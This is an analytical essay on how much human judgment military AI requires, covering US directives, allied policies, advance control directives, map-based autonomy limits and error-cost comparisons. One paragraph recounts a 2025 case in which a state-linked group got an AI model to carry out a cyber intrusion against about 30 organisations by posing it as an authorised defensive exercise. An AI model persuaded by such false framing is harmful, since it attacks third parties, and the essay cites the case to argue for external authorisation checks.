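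A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still make the decisions to use force. If so, the change concerns the earlier steps, which people would monitor rather than start. That still matters a good deal, because officers who query the software at least know what they asked, but they have to reconstruct why an unprompted target appeared. Directive 3000.09 does not cover these earlier steps, so the unpublished doctrine may be the main text that governs them.

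Hegseth announced another change, a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico on 30 September. It would be the twelfth combatant command and would bring scattered military drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Each service would set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

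The Autonomous Warfare Command is still a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't provide it.

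According to the memo, the command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with inexpensive drones. The quoted mission does not mention how much human judgment those forces need. One headquarters might apply the directive more consistently than separate drone programmes do. But its leaders might judge poorly how much human judgment is appropriate if their success depends on how many drones they field. Vincent reports that the Pentagon planned to discuss the command's powers over acquisition with Congress by the end of December, so it is too early to say which outcome is more likely.

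### British, NATO and Australian wording

America's allies mostly use the same adjective. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, set their policies side by side in 2026.

| | Main wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) |
| Britain | "appropriate human oversight" | Joint Service Publication 936 (November 2024) |
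| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Principles of Responsible Use (2021, revised 2024) |
| Australia | No settled phrase; requires lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | Defence AI policy (March 2026) |

Britain's position uses both sides' vocabulary. In its wider policy, the Ministry of Defence proposes to achieve "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". On this view, the appropriate level of involvement is whatever keeps control meaningful, and the quarrel in Geneva is partly about which word goes into a treaty. But "oversight" and "judgment" are not quite synonyms, because a person can oversee a machine by watching it without deciding anything, or exercise judgment before it starts and never watch it.

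NATO's "judgment and care" closely resembles the phrase the Americans offered in March 2026. NATO's principles and the British publication also cover AI in defence generally, so they apply to software that proposes targets, which the American directive leaves out.

Australia illustrates the problem of having no standard. The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software has recommended, and who asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Published Australian doctrine doesn't answer that question, and The Cove reports that in practice Australian commanders work to whatever standard the ally built into the tool. The scenario may be partly invented, but any army that borrows its allies' software faces the same difficulty, because the software's designers then decide what level of human judgment is "appropriate".

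### What "appropriate" rules out

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't define "appropriate" or make clear who decides. CNN also found the term open to interpretation. If Horowitz is right that the directive prohibits no particular weapon, one can fairly ask what the standard could exclude. The standard's defenders reply that testing, senior review and the law of war set the limits.

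To see how far the reply works, suppose a company offers the Pentagon a drone that hunts enemy soldiers through a half-deserted town for two days, with no radio link after launch.

Testing would keep the drone out of use if it often mistook civilians for soldiers or wandered out of the town, and with present technology the proposal would probably fail on these grounds. But tests only show whether a weapon does what its commander intends. Even if the drone passed every test, the results would not settle whether a commander should let it decide for two days who is trying to surrender.

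The senior officials would have to answer that question, and they could refuse. But the directive gives them little guidance beyond the word "appropriate", and their department is under orders to adopt AI faster. Vague terms in the law of war have gained clearer meanings over decades through manuals, trials and public argument about actual strikes. The Pentagon, however, doesn't publish its reviews of autonomous weapons, so outsiders can't learn what the officials have found appropriate or hold them to it in later reviews.

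The law of war is the firmest limit, since it binds the commander whatever the directive permits. It would forbid using the drone if the commander had no good reason to expect it to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering. But if test data suggested that it could recognise them, the ICRC and the American government might well reach different conclusions about whether using it was lawful, because they disagree about how specific a commander's judgment must be before an attack begins.

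The objection is therefore about half right. The American standard excludes weapons that are unreliable, untested or too confusing for their operators, which are the ones most likely to kill the wrong people by accident. But it doesn't reserve any particular decision for a human. It could reasonably satisfy someone who mainly fears malfunctions, provided the tests are good and nobody waives the review, but not someone who believes that a person must decide whether another person dies.

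The president needed only a memorandum to order the directive rewritten within 90 days. That flexibility is useful when software improves every few months, but it also means the restraint lasts only as long as the people in charge want it.

A government could make the standard firmer without signing a treaty. The Cove suggests that Australia publish a matrix covering each phase of targeting, the time available and the role of the AI, with a set procedure for every combination. Commanders would keep some flexibility because procedures would differ between situations, but they would have less discretion within each one. For the battery, one cell might permit autonomous fire at drones while the airspace is closed, and another might require an officer's approval whenever a helicopter is in the air. If the gun then shot down a helicopter, investigators could compare the commander's actions with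 the policy's requirements, which is hard to do when the policy requires only "appropriate" human judgment.

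## The case for commanding machines through orders and limits set in advance

Some advocates of military autonomy would command machines the way commanders have long commanded people they cannot contact. A submarine captain leaves port with a purpose, some limits and the authority to act within them, and may hear nothing more for days. Similarly, a commander would decide beforehand what a machine may do, where and for how long, and nobody would have to supervise it after that.

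In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey gives the practical reason for setting orders and limits in advance. Approving every shot requires a working radio link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and the war in Ukraine has made all three scarce. Carey calls the approval requirement "effectively dead". That overstates the case, because Carey also accepts that fibre-optic drones have a link nobody can jam and that less contested areas still leave time for deliberate approval.

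American policy already contains part of the idea. The Department of Defense directive calls for sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do this must stop or get further input from an operator. Scharre (2023) notes in an annotated copy that the original version limited only the time and the 2023 revision added the area.

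### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for machines that will be out of contact, or that act too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. It resembles the advance care directive that patients can sign when they expect to lose the capacity to make decisions, which records the treatments they would refuse.

Well before deployment, the commander starts working with a team of legal advisers and experts in simulation, decision science, the technology and military operations. They build a digital copy of the battlefield and run the machine through scenarios in it. They slow the simulation down for a cyber defence that reacts faster than anyone can follow, so that they can examine each decision, and speed it up for an undersea drone on a long, uneventful patrol. They use the results to decide what the machine may do,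 in what order, and which conditions trigger each action.

The commander then signs the directive. Devitt lists nine things it should contain:

- a general description of the machine, including its vulnerabilities
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it can cope with
- the types of mission it may carry out, and their parameters
- the legal and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
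- who is responsible for what, including the manufacturer
- safety procedures
- how to handle and retrieve a damaged machine
- what the machine must record for later review

Once out of contact, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the prescribed action. It keeps a log and sends it to the commander when contact returns.

Devitt says less about when a directive lapses. A directive covers a specified period in which people cannot intervene, so its authority presumably ends with that period. But the nine items do not include an expiry time or an instruction for what the machine should do if contact has not returned by then, so a commander would have to add both.

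Devitt is also cautious about autonomous weapons, arguing only that if using one is justified at all, a directive should set out the justification and expose it to scrutiny. The paper's uncontroversial examples include robots searching for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. Australia, which Devitt uses as a case study, has not adopted the idea.

The medical precedent isn't very encouraging. Devitt cites evidence that advance care directives often make little difference to the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways that nobody discussed beforehand. Devitt answers that planners can restrict a machine to a few foreseeable functions, and that the machine will not depart from what was agreed. The restriction should help, but the inflexibility looks more like a drawback, since a doctor or relative who sees that a directive no longer suits the patient's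 condition can at least argue about it.

One medical lesson does carry over well. A patient's directive loses validity if the patient signed it on misleading information, and Devitt similarly holds that a commander who saw only some of the relevant facts cannot be fully responsible. Staff who leave out bad test results therefore make the commander's signed approval less valid.

### Meaningful human command

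Devitt's directive resembles a contract. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a looser approach that extends mission command to machines.

Mission command was not designed for machines. "No military theorists imagined armed robot systems," the security scholar Robert Bunker wrote in a passage quoted by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA). In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) judged which principles of mission command could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues then revised his judgments.

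| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes" for shared understanding, meaning that a machine can hold a working model of the goals and constraints and that the commander can have good grounds for relying on it. They accept that a machine can't understand a mission as a person does. Their revised judgments rest on recent advances in AI and on a fictional example, which illustrates their model but can't show that any existing vehicle could do the same.

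In the example, a soldier needs immediate surgery and enemy air defences keep the helicopters away. The commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle, in ordinary speech, to get the casualty to surgical care. The vehicle offers a fast route over open ground, a partly covered one and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route and puts concealment ahead of speed. If the vehicle's exposure to detection rises above nominal limits, it must report immediately. If a detour would add more than 5% to the total travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

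The track is dusty, so the vehicle slows to stay hidden. That adds 2 to 3%, which is within its limit, so it only sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as disciplined initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is, because waiting beside a fallen tree might kill the patient. But the vehicle had more freedom out of contact than in contact. That rule would be dangerous for a weapon, because an enemy could loosen the weapon's limits by jamming its communications. A commander's later approval would not help the people it had already hit. For weapons, losing contact should leave the machine's authority unchanged or reduce it.

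### Marking where and when machines may act

Carey's proposal is stricter about this. It builds on existing naval practice. The commander of a warship with the Aegis air-defence system chooses among preset programs that allow different amounts of autonomy against different threats, rather than approving every interception. This suits a slow ship that mostly defends itself. But an attack drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy ground in a single flight, and a program strict enough for the village would needlessly remove most of the drone's autonomy over the empty ground.

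Carey's Lieber Institute article therefore proposes tying the program to a map. Commanders would divide the area into cells, classify each by risk and limit the autonomy allowed there for a set period. Each system would have a certified rating for the programs it can run. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could attack a defined class of target on its own. In a cell with a hospital, only a more highly rated drone could do so, and any other drone would need direct human control.

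The crew loads the map before launch, so the drone can follow it using its own clock and navigation even under jamming. When the period ends, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation. Navigation drifts without satellite signals, so Carey would not certify a drone for autonomous use in a cell where its likely position error exceeds the cell's tolerance.

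Armed forces already use kill boxes, which open an area to attack for a limited time, and no-fire areas. Carey proposes assigning each one a level of autonomy. After a bad strike, investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the area correctly and whether the drone's rating was justified.

The map's weak point is that people move after it is drawn. If several families take shelter in an "empty" cell an hour after launch, the jamming that made the map necessary may also stop anyone from correcting it. Carey admits that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work". Short time limits help, but how short they must be depends on how quickly civilians could arrive. A minefield between two armies might stay empty for hours, while a road out of a besieged town could fill up in minutes.

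Carey would also welcome maps drafted by AI once machines classify cells better than people do, provided that people still decide. But a commander who signs dozens of machine-drawn cells an hour may give each one no more thought than a hurried officer gives a suggested target, which is the problem the map was meant to solve.

A limit also needs something to enforce it. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group got an AI model to carry out most of an intrusion against roughly 30 organisations by presenting it as an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli concludes that the binding check on a machine's authority should sit outside the model, where an enemy's arguments can't affect it, and that a high-stakes action should abort unless authorisation arrives in time.

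Annett and Giordano prefer to build the commander's intent into the software. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they propose translating it into constraints and mathematical weights, which would keep long-term goals stable while the machine adapts to fast-changing events. Weights seem well suited to preferences such as concealment over speed, but they are a poor way to express a prohibition because a large enough expected gain can outweigh them. The boundary around a hospital therefore belongs in a separate mechanism of the kind Oktenli describes.

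### Extending the user's will

Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a weapon can remain under its user's control when nobody can reach it, though critics could object even if its limits hold. On this account, a machine extends its user's will if the user knows it well enough to foresee what it will do and can set limits that narrow the possible results. If a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed and sends a weapon that can do it, each hit carries out the soldier's decision, whether or not the radio works.

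Commanders exercise much of their control by choosing where and when a weapon operates. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon whose radar, sound and ground-vibration sensors can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. A competent user would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still operating. The user could also add a camera and require all the sensors to agree before the weapon fires.

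Wood contrasts such weapons with "will-offloading" systems, to which people surrender their judgment. Decision-support software can become one if its users simply defer to it. An officer who approves its suggestions at a glance may have less control than one who sends an unsupervised weapon into a carefully chosen area.

Wood's argument applies only if users act in good faith and the machine does not keep learning in the field. If the soldier knew about the risk to bulldozers and the weapon hits one, Wood would still say that the soldier was in control, much like someone who throws a grenade into a building where civilians may be hiding. Control in this sense makes the strike the soldier's own act, but the strike may still be reckless or illegal.

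The comparison with a grenade also has limits. A grenade explodes within seconds in a place the soldier chose, while an autonomous weapon may pick its target hours later. The weapon can carry out a commander's intent only if someone has expressed it in terms its sensors can detect. An order to attack "every armoured vehicle in this square" comes close to meeting that condition, but "anyone who threatens the convoy" does not, because a threat depends on what people intend.

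### A sample order

For the air-defence battery, an order that combines these proposals might look like this. The figures are only illustrative.

| Item | Order |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep the power station running without hitting friendly or civilian aircraft. |
| Authority | The battery may fire without approval of each shot, within the limits below. The duty officer may switch the firing mode off at any time. |
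| Area | Airspace within 3 km of the station, excluding the airspace over the school and any line of fire that crosses it. |
| Hours | 22:00 to 04:00, tonight only. The airspace is closed to all friendly and civilian aircraft for the whole period. |
| Target types | Objects that both radar and camera identify as an enemy attack drone, each with a confidence score of at least 95%. Nothing else. |
| Hold fire if | The sensors disagree; an object fits none of the known types; a friendly identification signal is present; a crewed aircraft is within 10 km; wreckage could fall on the school; or a sensor is faulty. |
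| Lost contact | If the link to headquarters fails, these limits stay in force and nobody at the battery may widen them. If the duty officer's wired stop switch fails, the battery stops firing. |
| Expiry | 04:00, after 40 engagements, or on any software change or unexplained shot, whichever comes first. The firing mode then switches off, and an officer must approve every shot until the commander signs a new order. |

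The confidence threshold is hard to set. Devitt warns that a score of 95% measures how well an object fits the model, which may differ from the chance that the label is right. The commander would need to know how often this classifier had been wrong at that score, at night and in similar weather.

The fixed expiry also protects people who can't contact the battery. A helicopter crew that knows the order ends at 04:00 can plan around it even if every radio is jammed, although a casualty at 02:00 would have to travel by road.

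### Whether reliability can stand in for understanding

Under mission command, a good subordinate can tell when an order no longer serves its purpose. US Army doctrine, quoted in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, calls for "an environment of mutual trust and shared understanding". The battery can follow every line of its order except the first, which states the purpose, because its software cannot use that information.

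Suppose the enemy sends 40 cheap decoys shaped like attack drones, followed by real ones. Every shot at a decoy complies with the order, but the firing mode switches off just as the real attack begins. An officer who noticed that the first few decoys carried no explosives might have started saving ammunition.

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) distinguish two kinds of trust. A soldier trusts a rifle because its behaviour is predictable. Trust between soldiers also requires some understanding of why a comrade acts, because training can't cover every situation they will meet. In their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they argue that an autonomous weapon fits neither case well. It adapts too much to be as predictable as a rifle, and it has no human reasons for a soldier to learn. They suggest giving it a specialist handler, as armies do with dogs, training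 it alongside its unit, and changing how armed forces develop and buy such weapons so that everyone understands them.

Supporters of advance orders reasonably reply that predictability is enough in familiar conditions, and that the order's limits on area, hours and target types are meant to keep conditions familiar. If the classifier has rarely made errors in tests against the drones, birds and weather likely over this station, the commander doesn't need it to represent what a power station is for. Scharre likewise observes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the think tank CNAS, that whether a weapon can perform lawfully may depend largely on its environment, its targets and how long it operates alone.

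The reply works for the battery on an ordinary night, but it leaves little of mission command. Devitt expects orders to machines to spell out many more options than orders to people do, which puts the machines' orders near the prescriptive end of the Australian doctrine's spectrum. Unlike Monash's subordinates at Hamel, the battery does not help shape the plan it must follow.

Tested reliability no longer substitutes for understanding when conditions change in ways the order's limits don't catch. A clock and a position fix can't show that the enemy has redesigned its drones to look like friendly ones, and learned systems can fail badly outside their test conditions. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies a truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool it.

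It is also a poor substitute when the order is broad. Testers can check whether a gun shoots down one type of drone in one patch of sky, but they can't do the same for "protect the convoy", because nobody can list all the situations that order covers. The casualty vehicle's mission was closer to this kind, so it needed initiative when the tree blocked its path.

Even a perfectly reliable machine can carry out an order that no longer makes sense. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire at midnight and jamming keeps the news from the crew of an automated air-defence battery, the battery will go on shooting down enemy drones that have already turned for home. Tests can show that the battery stays within its orders, but not that the commander would still want them carried out. If communications might fail before an order can be revoked, the commander has to make it expire early enough that following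 it for a few more hours would be tolerable.

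## The case for delegating only tasks that need little judgment

Some would divide authority by task. Machines would do work that is frequent, measurable and well bounded, such as following a radar echo. People would keep work that depends on purpose, values or unfamiliar circumstances, such as deciding what a ceasefire means for an air-defence battery. Because people would make the decisions that determine whether an order still makes sense, a machine would not be left following one that no longer does.

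The idea of giving machines the tasks that need little judgment dates back to at least 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, found that engineers were still citing the list sixty years later. Fitts considered machines better at speed, force, repetition and calculation, and people better at improvisation, judgment and perceiving patterns, though the human advantage in perceiving patterns has proved less durable.

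### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give the most developed modern version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They split a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from available data, so it includes recognising a shape as well as forecasting. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. For the battery, estimating that an object is 90% likely to be an attack drone is prediction, while deciding how much risk to a medical helicopter is acceptable to protect the power station is judgment.

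Machine learning has made prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to raise the demand for judgment. A better classifier finds more objects at longer range, and somebody has to decide what to do about them.

The exception is judgment that someone can state in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay contrast diagnoses that lead directly to one treatment with diagnoses such as diabetes or depression, where the treatment depends on the patient. The order "Shoot down attack drones over the empty fields" is like the first kind of diagnosis, and one decision by the commander can cover hundreds of drones. Whether to shoot at a drone over the school depends on whether children are inside and where the drone is heading.

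A task that needs little judgment may still be unsafe to delegate if good data is scarce, so Goldfarb and Lindsay also ask whether there is plenty of it. Logistics and administration usually have clear goals and good records, so they suit automation. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgments, so people should use machines as aids. Strategy and command have neither clear goals nor good data. A clear goal with sparse data is the dangerous combination, and their example is targeting error. The order "destroy enemy tanks" requires little judgment, but a weapon whose classifier was trained on few pictures of the enemy's new tank may still hit a tractor.

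An enemy can also make a task that needs little judgment need more. It can adopt tactics absent from the training data, or corrupt the data. It can put launchers beside a hospital, where the classifier can still identify them but the decision to strike is harder. A commander therefore has to keep reviewing which tasks to delegate.

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. Their case rests on economics and military history, and it shows at most that judgment will become more valuable. Armed forces may still fail to give officers the time or training to exercise it.

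### Orientation

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, gives machines a smaller role in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022). The OODA loop is US Air Force officer John Boyd's description of a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson holds that machines can't do the orienting, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay match prediction to "orient", which would make orientation the part that machines now do easily.

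Boyd used "orientation" to mean the picture of the world that people form from their culture, past experience and unfolding events. It affects what they look for and how they interpret what they find, so a machine can't complete it as a separate step and pass on the result. Johnson's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved an automated warning system that had mistaken sunlight on clouds for a missile attack. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than the handful of missiles reported. He inferred this from his knowledge of what a nuclear attack is for, which was not in the satellite data.

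Johnson's argument also gives reason to doubt that tasks can be divided by how much judgment they need. Johnson expects haste, habit and competition between states to blur the line between machine prediction and human judgment, and concludes that confining AI to tactical decisions would do little to contain its strategic effects. For example, if a battery shot down a neutral country's airliner, that tactical mistake would have consequences for the whole war.

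The argument is theoretical and is about "static, pre-defined, and isolated" algorithms. Johnson limits it to narrow AI and accepts that a general AI could in principle complete the whole loop. Models that can process the day's intelligence reports alongside the radar picture are less isolated than those Johnson describes. The battery's classifier still fits the description well, because it uses only a radar and a camera and assigns one of four labels.

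### Levels, functions and kinds of reasoning

Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have more practical tools for dividing the work. The best known is a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. In its later, simplified wording, the computer:

1. offers no help
2. offers a full set of options
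3. narrows the options to a few
4. suggests one
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves
6. gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts
7. acts, then always informs the person
8. acts, and informs the person if asked
9. acts, and informs the person if it decides to
10. decides everything and ignores the person

The person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 up, the person is out of the loop, at least for that action.

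A single level of automation is a poor description of a system that does several jobs. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For air traffic control, they favoured high automation in gathering and analysing information. They would let the computer do no more than suggest an action, except where the risk was low.

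The scale describes how work is divided but not which tasks a machine can do well. The engineer and former navy pilot Mary Cummings addressed that question in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) and applied her answer to weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017). Cummings extended a scheme by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen to distinguish four kinds of reasoning, using flying as the main example. Keeping an aircraft level is a skill, which a pilot practises until it is automatic. Working through the checklist for an engine fire means following rules. Knowledge-based reasoning is needed when no rule quite fits, as when Captain Chesley Sullenberger lost both engines over New York in 2009, judged that no runway was within reach and landed on the Hudson River. Expertise adds the intuition to make such choices quickly under great uncertainty.

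Skill-based tasks are the easiest to automate, provided the sensors are good enough, and rule-based tasks are often suitable too. Automation gets harder as uncertainty grows, because it becomes unclear which rule applies. In 2017, Cummings thought a drone could probably hit a fixed target on a military base, as some missiles already did, but didn't think one could confirm that it had found a particular person and that nobody else would be killed.

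### Dividing the battery's work

Applied to the air-defence battery, these tools might give the following division.

| Task | Function | Kind of reasoning | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Gathering information | Skill | 7 |
| Classifying them | Analysing information | Rules for familiar types, knowledge for new ones | 7 for familiar types; an officer identifies the rest |
| Prioritising targets | Choosing an action | Rules for arrival times, expertise for what to protect | 4 |
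| Deciding to fire | Choosing an action | Rules in closed airspace, expertise otherwise | 5, or 6 in closed airspace |
| Aiming and firing the gun | Carrying out the action | Skill | 7, once someone has authorised the shot |

"Firing" involves two tasks, aiming the gun and deciding to shoot. No person could aim fast enough, and little is lost by automating that. The dispute is over automating the decision to shoot. Level 6 would give the officer a few seconds to stop each shot, which is more automation than Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised for risky decisions. Defenders of Level 6 would have to show that closing the airspace had made the risk low.

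Part of prioritising is arithmetic that software can do, such as working out which drone will arrive first. But if two drones will arrive together, one heading for the turbine hall and the other for the workers' shelter, which to stop first depends on what the commander values more. Johnson describes a similar case, an AI triage assistant that NATO and Johns Hopkins University have been working on. Even if it estimated each casualty's chance of survival very well, someone would still have to decide whether to treat a badly injured civilian before a less badly injured soldier.

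The classifying row works only if the software can tell that an object is unfamiliar, and it leaves the officer with only the odd cases. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that leaving operators responsible for abnormal conditions may enlarge the problems automation was supposed to remove. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial systems, agree with other critics that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave. The table is a reasonable first design, but the battery's crew would have to try it out.

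### Comparing the cost of errors

Whether to use level 5 or level 6 is partly a question of numbers. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value. Their method needs each one's rate of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how often the thing to be detected really occurs. A simple version for the battery, with the cost of delay added, is:

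- **Machine's expected cost** = (attack drones × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (other aircraft × wrong-shot rate × cost of a wrong shot)
- **Officer's expected cost** = the same sum with the officer's error rates + (attack drones × share that get through because of the delay × cost of a miss)

The commander should delegate the shot if the machine's figure is lower.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Letting one attack drone through counts as 1 unit of harm, and shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft counts as 50. The machine misses 2% of attack drones and shoots at 1% of other aircraft. The officer misses 4% and shoots at 0.5%. Waiting for the officer lets through a further 10% of drones in a mass raid, but only 2% on a quiet evening. The example assumes the machine acts alone, so a supervisor who stopped some of its wrong shots would reduce the harm it causes.

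| Per 100 aircraft | Attack drones | Other aircraft | Machine's cost | Officer's cost | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass raid | 90 | 10 | 1.8 + 5 = 6.8 | 3.6 + 2.5 + 9 = 15.1 | Machine |
| Quiet evening | 10 | 90 | 0.2 + 45 = 45.2 | 0.4 + 22.5 + 0.2 = 23.1 | Officer |

The classifier is equally accurate in both rows, but the answer changes because on a quiet evening there are many more aircraft that could be shot down by mistake, and less to lose by waiting. A commander who knew only the classifier's accuracy could not tell which row applied.

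The figure of 50 is a judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, and testing the classifier cannot determine it. During the raid, the classifier does better than the officer until a wrong shot is as bad as letting 216 drones through. Anyone who considers the loss of a helicopter crew worse than that should leave the decision to fire with the officer.

The machine's error rate is uncertain too. In the raid, the machine is the better choice only if it shoots at fewer than about 2.7% of other aircraft. Suppose testers fly 50 friendly aircraft past the battery and it shoots at none of them. A machine with a true error rate of nearly 6% would pass this test about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate of 2.7% with the same confidence, testers would need about 110 flights without an error.

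More test flights help only if the raid resembles the tests. Suppose the commander is 90% sure that it does and that the machine will shoot at only 1% of other aircraft. The remaining 10% is the chance that something has changed, perhaps the paint scheme on the army's own drones, and that the machine will shoot at 30% of them. The average rate is then 3.9%, which raises the machine's expected loss from 6.8 to 21.3, above the officer's 15.1. With these figures, the officer is the better choice if the commander sees more than about a 6% chance that the tests no longer apply.

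A small chance of a very high error rate matters much more than ordinary uncertainty about the rate. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the expected harm is the same as at 1%. Routine testing is least likely to reveal the small chance of a very high rate.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss defensible rules other than minimizing expected cost. A commander whose priority is avoiding the worst outcome might keep the officer even at a much smaller chance of failure. Someone who accepts the argument from dignity won't let a machine decide to kill a person, whatever the expected benefit.

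### Whether the tasks can be separated

The calculation assumes that the officer's errors are independent of the machine's, which critics of dividing work by task doubt. The options that software puts on a screen already influence the choice, and Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* adds that oversight may be an illusion if a person relies on the same inputs as the machine. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) says that early intelligence and surveillance systems narrowed decisions before any human review began, but it gives no measurements.

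Suppose the battery's officer sees only the classifier's label, so that whatever misleads the machine usually misleads the officer too. In the bad case, the officer then approves shots at 20% of other aircraft instead of 0.5%. The officer's expected loss rises from 15.1 to about 24.9, which is worse than the machine's 21.3, because the officer now adds delay and very little protection.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, by Sorin Matei and Kyle Reed, makes the opposite case. Matei and Reed cite research suggesting that more information improves decisions only up to a point and then makes them worse, and they want AI to filter what each level of command sees. They open with a scene near Bakhmut in which a Ukrainian intelligence officer sees a single alert about a suspected armoured column and requests a strike without looking at the full video feeds.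 They see this as mission command working as it should. But the officer can't tell whether the software has left out something that would have ruled out the strike.

Commanders need a filter because no general reads every report, and human staffs have always supplied one. A commander can ask a staff officer what the briefing left out and why, but can't get that information from many classifiers. Filtering can also change what commanders attempt. McCauley (2026) argues in *Promise or peril?* that decision-support tools could alter calculations about violence and targeting, and with them the thresholds of warfare. An armed force that can find a hundred minor targets in an hour may start striking people it would once have ignored.

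The objection therefore succeeds only against a division of work that treats classifying as purely technical and leaves it to the engineers. The commander can instead decide the filter's settings, including how certain the software must be before it displays "enemy attack drone". The officer can also have a source of information that doesn't pass through the classifier, such as the raw camera picture or a telephone line to the helicopter base. A call to the base might prevent more wrong shots than a second officer looking at the same screen.

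### Whether judgment is still beyond machines

Lists of what machines can't do have become outdated. Fitts listed perceiving patterns among the things people do better than machines. To show the limits of machine vision, Cummings cited one algorithm that identified objects correctly 15.8% of the time among some 22,000 categories, and others that were right 60 to 70% of the time among 1,000. By 2021 the best models had passed 90% on the standard test with 1,000 categories. Language models now draft plans and compare courses of action, work that Goldfarb and Lindsay expected people to lead.

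Part of the case for dividing work by task weakens as machines improve. If people keep a task only because machines do it badly, they should give it up once tests under realistic conditions show that machines can do it well. Cummings described true expertise as beyond computers "for now", so this limit should be retested rather than treated as permanent.

Suppose a model trained on a general's past decisions correctly predicts new ones 98% of the time. Much of what looked like judgment could then be done by prediction, and the general might sensibly let the model decide routine matters. But the 98% measures only how often the model agrees with the general, not whether the general was right to accept so much risk to civilians or would accept it again after seeing the results.

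Improving a model's performance does more to help it handle new situations than to settle questions of value. Testers can check whether a model copes with unfamiliar drones by showing it some, but they can't test its judgment of how many drones the battery should let through to spare one helicopter in the same way, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. Even if the model proposed 50 and gave good reasons, someone with the authority to accept that risk for the helicopter's crew would still have to approve the figure.

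## How well military AI copes with unfamiliar situations and deception

Any view on how much to delegate depends on how often the system will be wrong in the conditions where the commander uses it. Current systems do well on the kinds of cases their designers trained and tested them on, but they are less dependable when conditions change or when an enemy deliberately alters those conditions. Target classifiers and language models fail in such different ways that evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

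### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

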